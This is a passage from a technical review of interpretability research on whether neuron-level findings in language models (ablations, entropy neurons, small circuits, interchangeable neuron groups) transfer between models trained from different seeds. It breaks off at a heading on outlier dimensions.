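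Research on whole layers has reached a similar conclusion. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, holds that measures of internal similarity cannot generally be expected to correlate with measures of similar behaviour. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) show analytically that in deep linear networks either kind of similarity can occur without the other. For example, if two networks of the form f(x) = W₂W₁x share W₁ but not W₂, their hidden activity is identical but their outputs differ. Braun and colleagues also find that internal and behavioural similarity are more closely linked in networks that tolerate noise in their weights, because these networks have much less freedom in how they represent a task.

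The gap exists within a single model too. Huang and colleagues tested explanations of what neurons represent and found that even those with high confidence scores had little causal efficacy (discussed in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*).

### Polysemantic neurons and their rarer triggers

Two polysemantic neurons can share one trigger without sharing the others. Take two neurons, i in model A and j in model B, that are either on (1) or off (0). Both fire on digits, which make up 1 per cent of tokens. Neuron i also fires on names of chemicals and neuron j on Portuguese words, each 0.05 per cent of tokens, and none of the three groups overlap. In a text of 100,000 tokens, each neuron fires 1,050 times, and 1,000 of those times the other fires too. Their correlation is

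(0.01 − 0.0105²) / (0.0105 × 0.9895) = 0.95

This is an excellent match by the standards of the search in GPT-2. But on the 50 chemical names, ablating i may change the output a great deal, while zeroing j changes nothing because j is already at zero. Whatever a researcher learned about i from chemistry texts would not hold for j.

The correlation is so high because the digits supply nearly all of the joint variation. Without the 1,000 digits, the correlation is practically zero. Weak responses affect it even less, because correlation depends on squared activations. If the private triggers produced only half the usual activation, they could be four times as common, at 0.2 per cent each, and the correlation would still be 0.95. Each neuron would then be inactive on one in six of the tokens that activate the other.

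A recurring neuron may be a much looser match than this, with an average correlation as low as about 0.70. At that correlation, if two on/off neurons have rare triggers, 30 per cent of each neuron's firing could come from triggers that don't activate the other. Recurring neurons seem less polysemantic than most, but a description that fits most of a neuron's activity can still omit a trigger that occurs on one token in 2,000.

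### Superposition and other causes of polysemanticity

Superposition is a hypothesis about how a network stores information, and one possible explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons. According to the hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular to one another.

In the smallest example, two features share one dimension. The network stores their strengths x₁ and x₂ as the single number h = x₁ − x₂, then recovers the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only one feature is present, it recovers both strengths correctly. If both are present at strength 1, h is 0 and the network loses them both. Sharing causes few such errors when features are rare. If each occurs independently on 1 per cent of inputs, both occur together on only one input in 10,000.

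*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this trade-off in small artificial networks, some of which developed polysemantic neurons alongside neurons with a single meaning. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated part of the work with 40 features and 20 dimensions. When each feature was absent from 30 per cent of inputs, 26 per cent of the features had a dimension to themselves. That share fell to 2 per cent when each feature was absent from 60 per cent of inputs.

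If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of 100 neurons that represent 200 features, with each neuron representing one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. But a layer can have polysemantic neurons even if it doesn't represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose one feature raises two neurons by 1 above their usual levels, while another raises the first neuron by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so the two features fit into two dimensions without overlapping, yet both neurons respond to both features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that polysemantic neurons also arise in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in trained models.

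Some neurons only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that fire for a word in two senses, such as the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. Most of them responded to the form of the word regardless of its sense, and only a few fit the superposition account.

These causes affect transfer differently. A neuron for the word form "bank" has one trigger but appears polysemantic because the word has two senses. A counterpart for the same form would also fire for both, so a prediction about it can still hold. If the features only lie at an angle to the neurons, model B may mix the same features differently. No single neuron would then match, but a linear map between the two layers could undo the difference. Under superposition, the rare features that share a neuron may well differ between seeds, which would produce private triggers like the chemical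 names and the Portuguese words.

### One job spread over several neurons

Neurons can also have different effects when their activations agree perfectly. Suppose model A has one neuron with an output weight of 1, and model B has two neurons with the same input weights as A's neuron and output weights of 0.5 each. All three neurons have the same activation a on every token, and the total contribution in each model is a. The correlation between A's neuron and either of B's is therefore 1. But zeroing A's neuron removes a, while zeroing one of B's removes only 0.5a.

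With k equal copies, ablating one removes 1/k of the signal. If two copies instead had output weights of 0.9 and 0.1, both would still correlate perfectly with A's neuron, but the effect of ablating one in B would depend on which copy the search picked.

This failure is fairly mild as long as later layers respond linearly. The effects in A have the right pattern across prompts, and a single measurement in B would determine the scale. Ablating the whole group of copies in each model would remove the discrepancy, but the copies in GPT-2 are only approximate, so a researcher would have to decide which neurons belong to the group.

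A nonlinear response can completely hide the effect of zeroing a neuron. Suppose a = 1 and a later component caps the combined signal at 0.5. Zeroing A's neuron lowers that component's output from 0.5 to 0, but zeroing one of B's copies still leaves a signal of 0.5, so the output doesn't change.

### Compensation by later layers

Other parts of the network can also compensate for an ablated part without being copies of it. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* reported it for whole attention layers in models trained without dropout, so it can develop without training with parts missing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined single attention heads, on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct contribution to the output was largest. Later layers compensated in several models, but imperfectly, noisily and to a degree that varied from head to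 head.

Later layers can offset part of an ablation's effect without changing how they respond to their inputs. Suppose a neuron adds 2.0 directly to a token's logit, and a later neuron reads this signal and subtracts half of it, so that together they contribute 1.0. Ablating the first neuron removes the 2.0 but also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1.0. In a second model, the neuron's counterpart might have the same activation and add the same 2.0, while the later neuron subtracts only a tenth of it. The same ablation would then lower the logit by 1.8.

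The gradient g includes reactions of this sort because it accounts for the later layers, but the rough estimate, which multiplies a neuron's output weights by the unembedding, omits them. Two neurons can therefore have matching activations and matching estimated effects on every token in the vocabulary, yet ablating them can have different effects.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They had four language models from different families judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the true-or-false signal in these neurons in steps, from its normal value through zero to its opposite and beyond, and measured how units downstream reacted. A neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it went from opposing the correct verdict by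 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9.

Downstream units reacted almost linearly to the signal within the range of natural activations. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues had picked units that write words for truth or falsity, so the proportion may not hold for others. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the reactions at other strengths with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. A component that switched on only when the signal failed would have shown a step instead. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* had found self-repair too noisy for a single explanation to seem likely, and the evidence for a single explanation comes from a narrow task and one well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small. But the experiment shows that some apparent repair is already in place before anyone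 intervenes.

The opposition also tended to be stronger when the first neuron's output weights aligned more closely with the later unit's input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). Those connections can differ between two models without affecting the correlation between their matched neurons. Llama had one main neuron, while the other three models had two. In the models with two, slightly weakening both signals together moved the downstream units by more than the sum of the effects of weakening each separately, because when only one was weakened, the other neuron kept supplying part of the signal.

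### An audit with known features

Bal's audit of July 2026 measured how well the quality of a match predicts a causal effect in a toy network whose features are known in advance. The network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and, after training, represents 22 of them well. Bal trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its activations. An SAE rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a larger dictionary, which here has 128. Each direction belongs to a unit that is active when the SAE uses it. One SAE could use four units at a time and recovered the features well. Another could use 13 and was a deliberately degraded example.

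Bal matched each known feature with the unit whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to it, ignoring sign. Bal then presented inputs containing only that feature, zeroed the matched unit, and divided the drop in the feature's reconstructed value by the average change in the other features' values. A high ratio means the unit affects its own feature and little else.

Across both SAEs, cosine similarity correlated with the logarithm of this ratio at r = 0.657. Better matches tended to have more specific effects, but match quality accounted for only 43 per cent of the variance (0.657² = 0.43). In the degraded SAE, the ratio was exactly zero for 17 of the 22 features, because the matched unit never fired in 500 samples with the feature present and zeroing it therefore had no effect. Bal suggests in the abstract that all 17 met the usual threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.90, but in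 the detailed account identifies only one, at 0.92. When Bal retrained both SAEs under stricter conditions, 18 features in the degraded one met the threshold, and 3 of their matched units never fired. Among pairs that fired, the correlation was 0.859 in the good SAE and 0.471 in the degraded one.

The good SAE also had two matches with cosines above 0.999 whose units never fired. In each case, the SAE had learned one unit for a pair of features stored in opposite directions, like x₁ and x₂ above, and that unit could fire only for the positive one. When Bal forced it to a negative value, the other feature's output rose strongly, an effect the unit never produced on its own.

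These results concern SAE features in a toy network, not neurons in networks trained from different seeds. (Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small, where 7 of 83 concepts had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven units never fired.) Bal also matched units by direction and found units with the wrong activity, which correlating activations would have exposed immediately. With neurons from separately trained models, the risk is instead that their activity may match while their effects differ. The figure of 0.657 is a reason not to substitute any one measure of similarity for an intervention, but because of these differences it doesn't estimate how well findings transfer between neurons.

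### How to test for transfer

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, has published a test that comes close to what is needed. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on the same layer of an image model, and paired their features by direction. For each pair, Li removed one feature, then separately removed its match, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output on the same images. If these changes are δ_A and δ_B, the error is

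ε = Σ‖δ_B − δ_A‖² / Σ‖δ_A‖²

summed over images. Predicting no effect at all would give an error of 1. Li counts a pair as passing if the error is at most 0.25, and in three settings 12, 41 and 70 per cent of pairs passed. After Li shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs did.

Li also computes the error at the layer where the features act, before later layers process the change. There it equals

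1 + r² − 2rcρ

where r is the size of the second contribution relative to the first, c is the cosine between the two output directions, and ρ is the cosine between the two activation patterns over all tokens. For units that rarely fire, ρ is almost the same as the correlation. If we pretend for a moment that two neurons write into a common frame, we can apply the formula to them:

| Pair of neurons | r | c | ρ | Error |
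|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared trigger, rare private triggers | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Single neuron and one of two half-weight copies | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Same activations, perpendicular outputs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Same activations, opposite outputs | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

Ranked by correlation, the first pair is the worst of the four. Ranked by error, it is the best.

Even a small error at the layer does not guarantee a small error at the output. One of Li's pairs had an error of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output, on images not used to select the pair. Both features in that pair passed through the same later layers. Two separately trained models also differ in their later layers, so such cases should be more common between them.

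The following is a proposal, not a published protocol, for adapting the test to neurons in two language models. The researcher would find counterpart neurons using one set of texts and test them on another. On each test prompt, the researcher would apply the same intervention at the same token in both models and record the change in the same output score, such as the margin between two possible next tokens. Output scores are comparable because the models share a vocabulary, even though their residual frames differ. Mean ablation is better than zero ablation here because it removes differences in the neurons' average activation from the comparison. With resampling or patching, the new value should come from the same source prompt in both models.

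Researchers then have to compare the effects input by input, using both their correlation and the error ε. Correlation alone would miss the difference between the half-weight copies, whose effects correlate perfectly but have an error of 0.25. Researchers should also report results separately for each known trigger and for weak activations. In the digits example, the error is only 0.10 over all tokens but 1 over the chemical names.

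If effects in both models were proportional to activation, B's own activations would predict the pattern of its effects as well as A's results do, and the experiment on A would add only their sign and size. One could also check whether A's results add more than this by comparing prompts on which the neurons are equally active.

Controls should match the counterparts in layer, firing rate and weight norm. Recurring neurons fire rarely and have large weights, so a random neuron from the same layer is too weak a control. Shuffling the counterparts among the recurring neurons, as Li did with features, would be stricter. Random directions are not a neutral alternative, since in experiments by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, adding them at about the same strength as the SAE features reduced the lexical diversity of a model's answers by about a third.

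Finally, the test needs a noise ceiling, the best agreement that the measurements allow. Li's pass-or-fail results on two halves of the test images agreed for about 99 per cent of pairs. Rounding can also limit agreement. When Yavuz repeated measurements made in low-precision arithmetic, they differed by up to 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. With resampling, the choice of source prompts adds noise too. To measure it, the researcher could split the source prompts in half, compute each prompt's average effect with each half, and correlate the two sets of averages within each model. If this gave 0.81 in A and 0.64 in B, the highest correlation to expect between the models would be √(0.81 × 0.64), or 0.72. A measured correlation of 0.60 would then be fairly close to perfect transfer, but if the ceiling were 0.98, the same correlation would mean that the two neurons really act differently.

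## What interventions on neurons have shown

In each of their five copies of GPT-2 small, Nandan and colleagues zeroed all the recurring neurons together and measured how much the copy's predictions changed. They then did the same with the neurons that have no close counterpart. Zeroing the recurring neurons changed the predictions far more, in every copy and at all three points in training. The result held when they changed the cut-off for excess correlation from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6.

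They measured the damage in two ways. One is the rise in loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The other is the KL divergence between the predictions before ablation, P, and after it, Q:

KL = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and they average the result over token positions. Suppose a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.8 and "Paris" 0.2. After an ablation, it gives each 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.19. The loss rises by 0.47 if the next token is "Rome" but falls by 0.92 if it is "Paris". KL divergence is therefore above zero whenever the predictions change, even when the change lowers the loss.

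When Nandan and colleagues zeroed the recurring neurons of one layer at a time, both measures rose much more for the first layer than for any other. Gurnee and colleagues note that many of the recurring neurons in the first two layers respond to a single word or word fragment and seem to extend the token embedding, the vector with which a token enters the residual stream. This may explain the larger rise, because every later layer receives the result, and removing these neurons gives those layers input unlike any they received in training. The first layer may also contain more recurring neurons than the others, in which case the experiment removed more of it.

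### The size of the control group

At 300,000 training steps, about 2,100 of the 36,864 neurons (5.71 per cent) recur. Nandan and colleagues describe the control as "all non-universal neurons", which would be the other 34,800 or so. They report that zeroing these neurons changed the predictions very little.

This is hard to believe, because training would have had to leave more than two fifths of the network almost unused. Each neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights, 768 output weights and a bias, so the control group would hold about 53 million of the model's roughly 124 million parameters. The control neurons are also active on more tokens than the recurring ones, which are inactive most of the time, so zeroing them should disturb the residual stream more often. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that fire very often tend to have a small excess correlation in both sizes of GPT-2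 and in Pythia-160M. Such neurons would be in the control group, and zeroing them would alter the stream at nearly every position.

The control may actually have been a random sample about as large as the recurring group, or the code may have zeroed fewer neurons than intended. If the groups were the same size, the result would be quite believable. But the recurring neurons have large weights, and without a control matched for weight size, the experiment still couldn't establish that recurrence itself makes a neuron important. It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-2 small depends heavily on its recurring neurons, but not that it hardly depends on the rest.

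Even with a perfect control, bulk ablation would not test causal transfer, because its result does not depend on how the recurring neurons are paired across copies. Suppose copies a and b have three recurring neurons each. Zeroing them one at a time raises the loss by 0.3, 0.1 and 0 in a, while zeroing their counterparts in b raises it by 0, 0.1 and 0.3. If the effects are additive, zeroing all three raises the loss by 0.4 in both copies, even though the most important neuron in each copy has a counterpart whose removal does not change the loss.

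### Entropy neurons

Single neurons look more promising if researchers identify them by what they write to the residual stream instead of by the tokens that activate them. The best-studied examples are entropy neurons, which change the confidence of a model's prediction while hardly changing the prediction itself. Entropy is higher, and the prediction less confident, when the model spreads its probability more widely over the possible next tokens.

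Gurnee and colleagues came across them by looking at the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium, which they expected to be especially useful. Most responded to the marker at the start of a text. But the neuron with the 15th-largest weights, number 945 in the last layer (L23.945), stood out because its effect on the logits, calculated by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix, varied less across tokens than that of any other neuron in the model. Since a last-layer neuron can influence only the final prediction, this one seemed to do almost nothing.

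The explanation lies in the final LayerNorm, the normalization step between the last layer and the unembedding. We can split the residual vector there into a part v that affects the logits and a perpendicular part u that the unembedding maps to almost nothing. LayerNorm divides the vector by s, the standard deviation of its entries. Leaving aside its other steps, which neighbouring weights can absorb, the logits are then

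logits ≈ W_U v / s, where s² is proportional to |v|² + |u|²

An entropy neuron writes almost entirely into u. It increases s without changing W_U v, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and therefore probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. If the neuron makes u long enough to double s, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83.

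To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the activation of L23.945 at a series of values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As they raised the activation of L23.945, the LayerNorm scale and the entropy both increased sharply, while the rank of the correct next token stayed mostly the same. Whether the loss rose or fell depended on whether the model had been too confident or not confident enough. A neuron in the layer before, L22.2882, has output weights that point in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886), and raising its activation lowered the entropy. GPT-2 small has a similar pair with even stronger effects.

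The 20 controls excluded neurons with very large weights, so this experiment alone does not separate the effect of the direction in which L23.945 writes from the effect of the size of its weights. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues separated the two in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). They set a last-layer neuron to its average activation and measured the absolute change in loss, the total effect (TE). Then they repeated the ablation with the LayerNorm denominator held at its original value, which gave the direct effect (DE). The share of the total effect that passes through the normalization is 1 − DE/TE. If an ablation changes the loss by 0.05 normally and by 0.01 with the denominator held fixed, that share is 80 per cent.

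Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated six entropy neurons and 100 random last-layer neurons in GPT-2 small, using 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the denominator removed much of the ablation's effect for the entropy neurons, in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons. Because mean ablation preserves a neuron's average activation, the effects cannot come from a constant signal like that of the twelve neurons Yavuz zeroed in Qwen3.

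Stolfo and colleagues also located the part of the stream that the unembedding barely passes on to the logits. They decomposed the unembedding matrix into 768 perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix passes it on. The values drop sharply towards zero around the 755th direction, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the dozen or so directions after that. To look for similar neurons in other models, Stolfo and colleagues computed the fraction of each neuron's output weights that lies in the weakest 1 per cent of directions. Neurons with a high fraction tended to act mainly through the normalization in models of very different sizes from several developers: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

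This comes close to a finding that carries over from one model to another. A researcher can tell from a new model's weights which neurons probably act on confidence, before running any text through the model. However, about 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect goes through the normalization in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, compared with only 30 to 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that training choices such as dropout are partly responsible. In a version of Pythia-160M with dropout, the weakest directions of the unembedding were noticeably weaker than in an otherwise identical version without it.

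Even the sign of a neuron's effect can depend on what else is in the residual stream. Suppose the visible part of the residual vector has length 4 and the invisible part has length 3, for a total length of 5. If an entropy neuron adds 1 to the invisible part in the same direction, the total rises to 5.66 and the logits shrink. If the invisible part already points the other way, the same addition shortens it to 2 and the total falls to 4.47, so the logits grow and the model becomes more confident. This may be why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw the entropy fall when they raised the activation of L23.945. To predict such a neuron's effect in a second model, a researcher would need to know what the other neurons in that model had written to the residual stream.

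Stolfo and colleagues used the same approach to find a second type of neuron. Token frequency neurons shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text, which moves the prediction towards or away from plain word frequencies. Neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens, and this makes the model less confident because the model already overpredicts them. The neuron's effect on confidence therefore depends on a bias of the whole network, which another network may not share.

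### Neurons that switch off an attention head

Gurnee and colleagues found other neurons that act on attention heads, the units that move information between token positions. A head divides its attention among the current token and those before it, in shares that add up to 1, and copies information from each in proportion to its share. Heads often direct nearly all their attention at the marker that begins the text. This has little effect, because the information copied from the marker is small: for the median head in GPT-2 medium, it is 19.4 times smaller than that copied from an average token. If a head's share for the marker rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the other tokens' combined contribution falls to a fifth of its previous size.

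A neuron in an earlier layer can make a head attend to the marker by writing a vector that increases the head's attention score for it. To find candidates, Gurnee and colleagues calculated from the weights how strongly each neuron's output would match the marker in each head. They then tested the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4, L4.3594, on head 0 of layer 5. On many tokens, they removed the neuron's contribution from the input of that head only. When the neuron had been active, this lowered the head's attention to the marker and made the head's output larger. They give five more examples of neurons that switch heads on or off.

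A researcher would have to match the attention head as well as the neuron to carry this finding to another copy of GPT-2, because the effect on the final prediction depends on what that head does. If L4.3594 had a counterpart that fired on the same tokens but acted on a head with a different function, the intervention would have the same local effect but a quite different effect on the prediction.

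### Whether neurons with the same role fire on the same tokens

Gurnee and colleagues found both kinds of neuron by searching through weights, and they present them as a more abstract form of universality than matching activations. Stolfo and colleagues likewise identified entropy neurons separately in each model. Neither study shows that an entropy neuron in one copy of GPT-2 is active on the same tokens as one in another copy. Without such a match, we can predict that the second copy contains neurons that regulate confidence, but we can't predict which inputs will lead a particular neuron to do so.

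There is some reason to doubt that neurons with the same signature in their weights play the same role, even within a single model. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of text and then repeated them. During the repetition, when the next token is easy to predict, the average activation of four of the model's six entropy neurons changed substantially. They then capped each neuron's activation at its average over the first 100 tokens. Capping neuron 11.2378 lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70 per cent, so its activity had been reducing the model's confidence. Capping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy.

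The activity of 11.2378 also depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled the strongest induction head in GPT-2 small, the neuron's activation during repetition fell considerably. With three such heads disabled, it fell almost to its level on the first 100 tokens. On ordinary text, the neuron seems to increase the loss slightly when a confident prediction is right and prevent a large loss when it is wrong. Another model could well split these functions between neurons, for example with one for repeated text and another for uncertain names. A search by correlation might then find no matching entropy neurons, even though both models have them.

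The check would be simple because the five copies of GPT-2 small and of GPT-2 medium are public. One could find the entropy neurons in each copy from its weights and then correlate their activations across copies. If the neurons matched, they would be well suited to a transfer test, because their mechanism is known and entropy, the score to measure, means the same thing in every copy.

### Small circuits made of neurons

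Most behaviours do not depend on one neuron with a known mechanism, so researchers try to explain them by finding a circuit, a small set of internal units that is enough to produce the behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the belief that circuits of neurons would be too large and too hard to interpret. Because of that belief, researchers have mostly built circuits from the dictionary features of sparse autoencoders.

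One experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to rank all units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two logits, and kept the top k as the circuit. They then scored the circuit on 40 further pairs. To measure faithfulness, they ablated every unit outside the circuit by setting it to its average activation, and calculated the fraction of the logit difference that remained. To measure completeness, they ablated the circuit instead. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and 0 with all units ablated. If 3.8 remains after ablating everything outside the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. If 0.2 remains after ablating the circuit, completeness is 0.05.

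About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control its choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Dictionary features did no better in circuits of the same size.

Earlier comparisons had favoured dictionary features for two reasons. First, researchers had often used the entries of the MLP block's output vector as their "neurons", and circuits of those entries need about 100 times as many units. This is expected, because the entries are in the residual stream's coordinate system, which has no privileged axes. Second, neurons still came out slightly behind under the standard method for estimating effects, which averages gradients at several points between two activation values. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues replaced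 the nonlinear steps with linear approximations in the gradient calculation. They scored the resulting circuits on the original model, so the approximation affects only which neurons are chosen.

They also traced the model's reasoning on questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. For this question, their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the activations changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. By multiplying the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron by factors between 0 and 2, they could also switch the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of 50 questions.

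The six groups match categories that other researchers had found in a different model using learned features instead of neurons. The two models therefore appear to go through similar steps, but this doesn't show that any neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. If neurons in the agreement circuit recurred across seeds at the 1 to 5 per cent rate found in GPT-2, only 2 to 10 out of 200 would have a close counterpart. The true number could be higher, since syntax neurons are one of the recurring families and the circuit consists of neurons that matter. Finding out would require training Llama again from another seed, which would be very expensive.

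### The Lion King neurons

A more widely discussed case for single neurons is an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published on 15 October 2026. Its central estimate, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, is that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, had one main job, often with small related offshoots. (A pole is presumably one sign of a neuron's activation, since neurons in gated blocks can be strongly positive or strongly negative.) Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the example of a neuron in an image classifier that fires for the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Cammarata reinterprets it as a detector of pointed objects, which also fires for cats' faces and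 pool tables but not for a dobermann's face.

Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of them, and he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. The statistical error is about 4 percentage points. Deciding what counts as one meaning adds more uncertainty, because a broad enough description can cover many unrelated triggers. As thezvi points out, the figures are not directly comparable, so they do not show a jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent.

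If Cammarata is right, one obstacle to transfer becomes smaller, because two neurons with the same main function would have fewer inputs that activate only one of them and on which their effects could differ. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted by Hindustan Times, objects that one may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. The "small related offshoots" are a concern for transfer for the same reason. Even if every neuron had one clear function, those functions could be distributed differently across the neurons of networks trained from different seeds.

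Yavuz describes an experiment in which Cammarata tested Qwen3-32B on a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. Cammarata selected 18 neurons from a graph of which units influence which, and removed them. The model then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 after the removal of 18 random neurons from the same layers. Yavuz accepts this as a genuine causal experiment with a suitable control, but notes that the public account omits the reason for choosing 18 neurons and the exact method of removing them. It also leaves open whether a smaller or entirely different group would have had the same effect.

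### Interchangeable groups of neurons

Yavuz answered these questions for smaller models. Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, counting the empty one, which is few enough to test them all. Yavuz chose the twelve separately for each question. He took the six with the largest measured effects and then the six with the largest estimated effects, to avoid ruling out in advance neurons with little influence on their own.

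The twelve neurons in the questions about capital cities seem to supply only a steady signal. Intervening on several of them together had almost exactly the sum of their individual effects (R² = 0.99). One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions and on ten new ones. A neuron with a large, stable and additive effect would usually be an excellent candidate for a finding that transfers to another network, but here there was no sign of knowledge about particular capitals.

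In a separate experiment, Yavuz wrote two-step questions similar to the riddle in Cammarata's essay, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. He then replaced the neurons' values with their values from the simpler first-step question. An answer "flips" when the model comes to prefer the first step's answer, such as "Simba", to the correct one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
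|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all twelve neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Also flipped by each of two subsets with no neuron in common | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer, range over questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Smallest subset for the *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. But the full group was rarely necessary, and in 17 of the 28 flipped cases, either of two separate subsets of it was enough to flip the answer. Yavuz identified these subsets by the margin between the two logits and did not check them by letting the model write out its answer. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, the four subsets that Yavuz did check this way all contained the same two neurons, so not every neuron in a group is replaceable.

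Interchangeable subsets of neurons make it hard to define a causal neuron's counterpart in another model. Suppose patching any of the neurons p, q, r and s in model A lowers the margin by 1.5, and the margin is 2.5. Any two of the four then flip the answer. One researcher might report p and q, while another studying an identical copy of the model reports r and s. They would wrongly conclude that the two models use different neurons. If model B has exact counterparts of all four neurons but a margin of 5, flipping the answer takes all four, so a prediction that the counterparts of p and q will suffice is wrong.

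The difficulty arises partly because researchers ask which neurons flip an answer. An answer flips only when the change in margin passes a threshold, which depends on how confident the model was beforehand. Among the questions with a margin below 4, 13 of 15 had two separate subsets that flipped the answer, compared with 4 of 13 among those with larger margins. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.) In the invented example, each neuron changes the margin by 1.5 in both models, so a comparison of effect sizes would have found perfect transfer. The amount by which each neuron changes the margin is a better finding to carry from one model to another than a list of the neurons that flip the answer.

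Adding up the effects of single neurons predicts the effect of patching several only if each neuron's effect is about the same whether or not the others are intact. This was roughly true in the two-step questions. A sum of single effects, scaled down by about a fifth, accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the variance between subsets of neurons, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted noticeably. The scaling means that a neuron's effect is on average somewhat smaller when others have already been patched.

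Part of the effect was not specific to the question. When Yavuz replaced the twelve neurons' values with those from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still typically fell by 85 to 92 per cent, compared with more than 150 per cent for the matching first-step question. A test of transfer should therefore use both kinds of source prompt. Otherwise, neurons in two models might give matching results only because disturbing either one disrupts the answer.

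### The missing pairwise test

None of these studies compares, prompt by prompt, the effect of a neuron in one network with the effect of its counterpart in a network trained from another seed. A brief literature search found no published experiment that does, but it could have missed a recent preprint or a result in an appendix.

Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. Gurnee and colleagues counted about 1,530 recurring neurons in copy a of GPT-2 small. Ablating each of them, and its counterpart in each of the other four copies, on 200 prompts would take about 1.5 million runs. The model is tiny by current standards, and by a rough estimate one modern graphics card could finish the runs in a day. The prediction and suppression neurons of the last layer would be a good place to start, since findings about late neurons should transfer most readily. If the effects of these neurons in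 one copy failed to predict those of their counterparts in another, findings about neurons in the middle of the network would be unlikely to transfer either.

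## Outlier dimensions of the residual stream

Outlier dimensions are residual stream coordinates whose values or weights are far larger than the others' across most layers. They look easier to match across models than neurons do, because most large transformers have a few, a researcher can spot them without comparing models, and disabling one or two can ruin a model's output. Whether they are more stable than neurons depends on what has to stay the same across models: their indices, their presence, or their effect.

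### How researchers detect outlier dimensions

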